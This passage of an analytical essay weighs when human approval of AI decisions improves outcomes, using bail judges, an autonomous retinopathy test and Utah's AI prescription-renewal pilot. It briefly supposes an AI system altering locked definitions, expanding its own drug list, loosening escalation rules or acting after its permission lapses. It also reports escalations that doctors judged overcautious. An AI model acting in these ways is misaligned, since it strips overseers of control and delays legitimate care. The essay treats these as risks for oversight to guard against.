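People are bad at staying alert while a mostly reliable system produces one acceptable proposal after another, and all of these measures require it. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone*, a 2026 design proposal, therefore builds human authority into the sequence of the work. It defines *non-delegable junctures* as stages for which people must write the quality standards themselves, however capable the AI agent is.

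The paper applies this to qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort texts such as interviews into categories. It identifies three junctures: choosing and organising the background knowledge, refining the codebook that defines the categories, and checking the interpretation through discussion. One agent helps develop the method, and a separate agent applies it. The knowledge people have settled on is locked, so the second agent can't quietly change a definition to make a difficult interview fit. Each step leaves a record, so auditors don't have to trust the agent's own account of its reasoning.

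In the hospital, doctors and pharmacists would write the criteria for stopping a blood thinner, and the system would apply them but could not change them. This suits work where people can settle most of the hard questions beforehand. It gives less protection to a patient whose situation the criteria don't cover.

The design also can't ensure that anyone thinks at the decision point. A researcher with a deadline could ask a chatbot for a codebook, change two words and lock it. She would have time to read it, since she would be approving one document instead of 5,000 proposals. But the analysts in the Anthropic trial had time too, and their agents still influenced this kind of choice about method. A laboratory that adopts the design could have some researchers draft the codebook without AI and compare the results.

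## When do outcomes improve if no person approves each case?

All of these safeguards take time or money, and they are worth it only if a person's approval improves the decision. Approval can also make the decision worse, as in the invented blood-thinner cases, where the doctor added 50 wrong decisions per 1,000 by overruling the more accurate system in half of their disagreements. Unlike the military argument about speed, this argument against requiring approval applies even when the doctor has plenty of time.

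Besides causing the delays described earlier, requiring approval can leave some patients without any decision, because no professional is free to make one.

### When people and AI systems decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined how common this pattern is by pooling 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI systems did alone and together. In more than 95% of the combined arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI output, so the analysis comes close to a test of human approval.

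The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that researchers can compare different tasks. Across 370 effect sizes, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. But they did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. The average hides large differences:

| Condition | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
| --- | --- |
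| All experiments | −0.23 |
| The person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI system was better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

One of the experiments shows both patterns. An AI system was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photos of birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the system's help, still worse than the system alone. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with help, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Showing people the system's confidence made no significant difference.

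In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They found a similar pattern across 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, people or AI. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models it covers are probably older than those organisations now use.

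The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the combinations, because each experiment identifies the better performer after the fact, while a hospital has to choose in advance. If the hospital doesn't know whether its doctors or its system is better at a task, keeping both may be the safer choice. The findings are a reason to find out which is better, and to consider dropping case-by-case approval where the system is clearly better.

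### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake, so evidence from real decisions is more valuable. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. When deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, the judges could legally consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases.

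Those overrides are hard to test because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have appeared. The researchers relied on the court's more or less random assignment of judges to cases, which meant that different judges saw similar defendants.

Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct by 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see misconduct by 13%. Extending that line to a 100% release rate gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14%. This is the estimate for an algorithm with its cut-off at that score, since it would recommend releasing everyone below it. The researchers repeated this for many cut-offs so that they could compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, and a judge wouldn't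 look worse just for being lenient.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. On Raz's account of authority, most of them would have had reason to treat the recommendation as binding.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent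 crime while on release. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The court can't reliably pick out the best judges and let only them override recommendations, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. It could more easily train all judges to focus on the factors that the better judges used.

The study is strong evidence about quick overrides. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes, so they might have done better with more time and information. Arrests depend partly on where police patrol, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. The findings are hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once.

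### An eye test that no doctor has to read

Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and early treatment can prevent blindness. Fewer than half of US patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that staff in an ordinary clinic can use without an eye specialist. They photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it detects more than mild retinopathy.

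Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and could analyse results for 819. The system flagged 173 of the 198 people who had the disease it tested for. Its adjusted sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that it catches, was 87.2%, and it correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease. Both figures beat targets that the researchers had discussed with the FDA, although the uncertainty range for sensitivity, 81.8% to 91.2%, includes values below the 85% target. At least one author was affiliated with IDx, the company that made the system.

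A careful specialist might catch more than the 87% of cases that the automated test catches, but many patients never see one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy that needs attention. If half of the 1,000 see a specialist who never misses a case, she finds about 100 of the 200. If 90% take the automated test during a clinic visit, it finds about 157. The test's advantage may be even larger, because in earlier studies ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases. A randomised trial described in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* found that an autonomous test raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

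The permission covers only adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The system gives no diagnosis if the photographs are too poor, which happened to about 4% of participants. An eye specialist examines the people it flags before anyone treats them, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit. The serious risk is a wrong all-clear, because the patient may go home without seeing anyone who could correct it.

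According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer takes on liability by contract in place of the clinicians, which is unusual. That makes sense here, since a nurse who photographs an eye cannot check the result. A clinic can stop using the test at any time, and US law lets the FDA order the recall of a dangerous device.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions. A patient selects a drug that a licensed provider has already prescribed and answers questions about their health. The system then proposes a renewal for up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections.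 Under the original plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and the system would then act alone in that class.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy granted the permission together with the agency that licenses professions, because it can't grant one alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. This permission is weaker than the eye test's, because the FDA can decline to intervene without vouching for the program.

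The evidence at launch was also weaker. Doctronic told regulators that its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company did the review itself, and treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing an old prescription.

After five months, TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported better evidence. The system proposed renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest. Doctors agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. For every 1,000 requests, the system would therefore have issued about 65 renewals that a doctor would have held back. Doctors considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

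Removing approval would make a difference only for those 65 patients, and the figures don't show whether they would be worse off. Some might have had a dangerous interaction, and others might have run out of medicine while waiting for a blood test. The 91% is also hard to interpret, because the doctors judged each case from information the system gathered. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients sometimes mention a headache or a rash at a renewal visit, and a clinician then considers whether the drug caused it. A doctor who reads the system's summary won't learn about a rash if the system never asked about one.

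During the period these figures cover, a doctor reviewed every proposed renewal, so the pilot had not yet tested what happens without that review. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The state declined, and in July the board still wanted it halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The agreement lasts 12 months, so it should expire around the end of 2026 unless the state extends it.

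| | Retinopathy test | Utah renewals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gave the standing authorisation | The FDA | The state's AI office and licensing agency |
| Evidence beforehand | A trial with 900 participants and targets set in advance | The company's own review of 500 urgent care cases |
| What people still do | Specialists examine everyone the system flags | Doctors review every case at first, then only escalated ones |
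| Who is liable | The manufacturer, by contract | Unclear, though Doctronic has malpractice insurance |
| How the permission can end | The FDA can order a recall | It expires after 12 months |

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, says the Utah contract doesn't make clear how accountable Doctronic is if errors injure patients. She also warns that vendors may later change a system substantially with less scrutiny than it got at the start. The makers of the eye test avoided this with at least one new version, which used a cheaper handheld camera and captured less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study of that version, which the researchers designed with FDA input and ran at eight clinics.

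### A right to a better machine

If a system decides better than people do, a legal right to a human decision could harm those it is supposed to protect. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, makes this argument about governments that use machines to hand out benefits or punishments. He considers four possible grounds for the right:

- People might make fewer mistakes overall.
- Those affected might need a chance to take part and give their reasons.
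- Machines might fail to give reasoned judgements about individuals.
- Machine decisions might have bad effects on society, for instance by concentrating power.

Huq concludes that none of these reasons justifies a general right. On the first, he points out that a human check may add more errors than it removes. On the second, he doubts that people always find an official more respectful than a machine, since a welfare applicant may feel humiliated when a stranger judges her.

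His example of a harmful human check comes from American sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply and nearly doubled in some places. Discretion made sentences less consistent, but it may not have made them less just, because guidelines can be consistently too harsh.

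Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. The system's confidence must match its accuracy, and it must also avoid flawed training data, meet the standards of its industry, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He would keep machines out of decisions that depend on ethical judgement or where there is nothing suitable to predict. For example, an algorithm should not rate teachers if no measure captures how well they teach.

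The case of Catherine Taylor, which Huq himself discusses, is hard for his view. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she was refused federal housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into it. A well-calibrated system would still make some mistakes like this, and its good average accuracy would do little to help her. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), a paper on people whom such rules fit badly, therefore examines whether a rule takes enough account of the individual, how uncertain its output is, and how much harm a mistake would do.

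Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes how appeals can backfire. If mostly wealthy parents contest their children's low grades, and the grades were correct, human reviewers may introduce errors in their favour. The article recommends focusing reviews on how well the tool performs overall. That wouldn't have helped Taylor quickly. An agency could review the tool's overall performance and also hear appeals, and it could limit the risk of such errors by requiring new evidence for an appeal, such as proof that the check had confused her with someone else.

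Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and might never be. They also argue that relying on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. But they agree that people often review algorithmic output badly, so their argument supports having people make some decisions without the algorithm more than having them approve its output. Evidence that oversight fails, such as Green's, doesn't by itself show that the system should act alone.

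### Which objections could better evidence answer?

The most basic objection is that accuracy on a measured outcome leaves out whatever nobody measured. The eye test looks only for retinopathy. In the trial, it didn't flag six of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, which a specialist might have noticed and which is a possible sign of glaucoma, another cause of blindness. Researchers could find out how much this matters by following patients' eyesight for several years, and Utah could track hospital admissions as well as doctors' agreement. But data can't settle how many missed cases of glaucoma would outweigh an extra case of retinopathy found early. That is a judgement about harm, like the loss in the hospital's review threshold.

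Evidence is more useful for dealing with changing conditions. An almost identical version of the eye test had caught 97% of cases in a laboratory study, ten percentage points more than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues think this is partly because the experts in the clinic trial had better and wider images than the system. A system should be tested where people will use it, and again after a change. No trial can cover conditions that don't exist yet, so permission with an end date is safer than permanent permission.

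Errors at scale are harder to study because the worst ones are rare. A faulty update can cause a system to misread every patient's dose, whereas a tired doctor may misread only one. Suppose a system handles 10,000 prescription renewals a day and makes 50 errors where doctors would make 100. If a bad update adds 2,000 errors a day, one day cancels 40 days of benefit, and a week cancels 280. How quickly someone notices the fault can therefore matter more than a small advantage in accuracy.

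A company can plant faults in a test copy and measure how long its monitoring takes to find them, but it can only plant faults it has thought of. It can also limit the damage from a fault by releasing an update to 1% of patients first. An advantage of having doctors approve every case is that they might notice a sudden run of strange doses. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that systems without a clinician lose this continual feedback. Having doctors review random cases would restore some of it.

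People may also lose the skill they need to step in. If Utah's system went down after doctors had gone ten years without handling routine renewals, the doctors would be slower and might make more mistakes. But requiring doctors to approve each case doesn't reliably prevent this. In the endoscopy research described earlier, the doctors whose skills declined were still working alongside AI. A doctor who just clicks "approve" 200 times a day may get no more practice than one who never sees the cases.

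A hospital could measure skill loss by having some doctors regularly decide cases unaided and comparing their accuracy over several years. Most of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' two analyses can't show this loss, and the 2026 paper says its estimates don't establish effects on learning or the retention of skill. How much skill is worth preserving depends on the task. Staff at an ordinary clinic never knew how to diagnose retinopathy, so they lose no skill by using the eye test, but a hospital has to be able to manage blood thinners when its computers fail.

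### Approving cases and controlling the system

The evidence for skipping approval concerns individual cases and doesn't support giving up authority over the system that decides them. The bail study compares judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, so it shows that the algorithm ranked defendants by risk better than most judges did, but not what share of defendants a city should release. Even if the algorithm decided every case, someone would still have to set the risk cut-off for release by weighing the liberty of people who haven't been convicted against the harm some of them might do.

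People can also keep authority over Doctronic's system without approving each renewal. The state could let it renew a blood pressure drug without a doctor and still decide which drugs are on its list, demand data on errors, and refuse to extend the agreement. People would lose authority over the system if it could add drugs to the list, loosen its rules for escalation, or keep issuing renewals after its permission expired. A high rate of correct renewals would not justify giving it any of these powers.

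Control over the system can become a formality too. An office that extends a permission every year after reading the vendor's own summary exercises no more judgement than a doctor with forty seconds per case. The office needs independent data on errors, staff who can interpret them, and another way to serve patients if it stops the system. It also needs to involve the right people early. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state signed it. A doctor who would have caught a problem in a single case has to be able to raise it before the office grants the permission, because a mistake in the permission affects every patient it covers.
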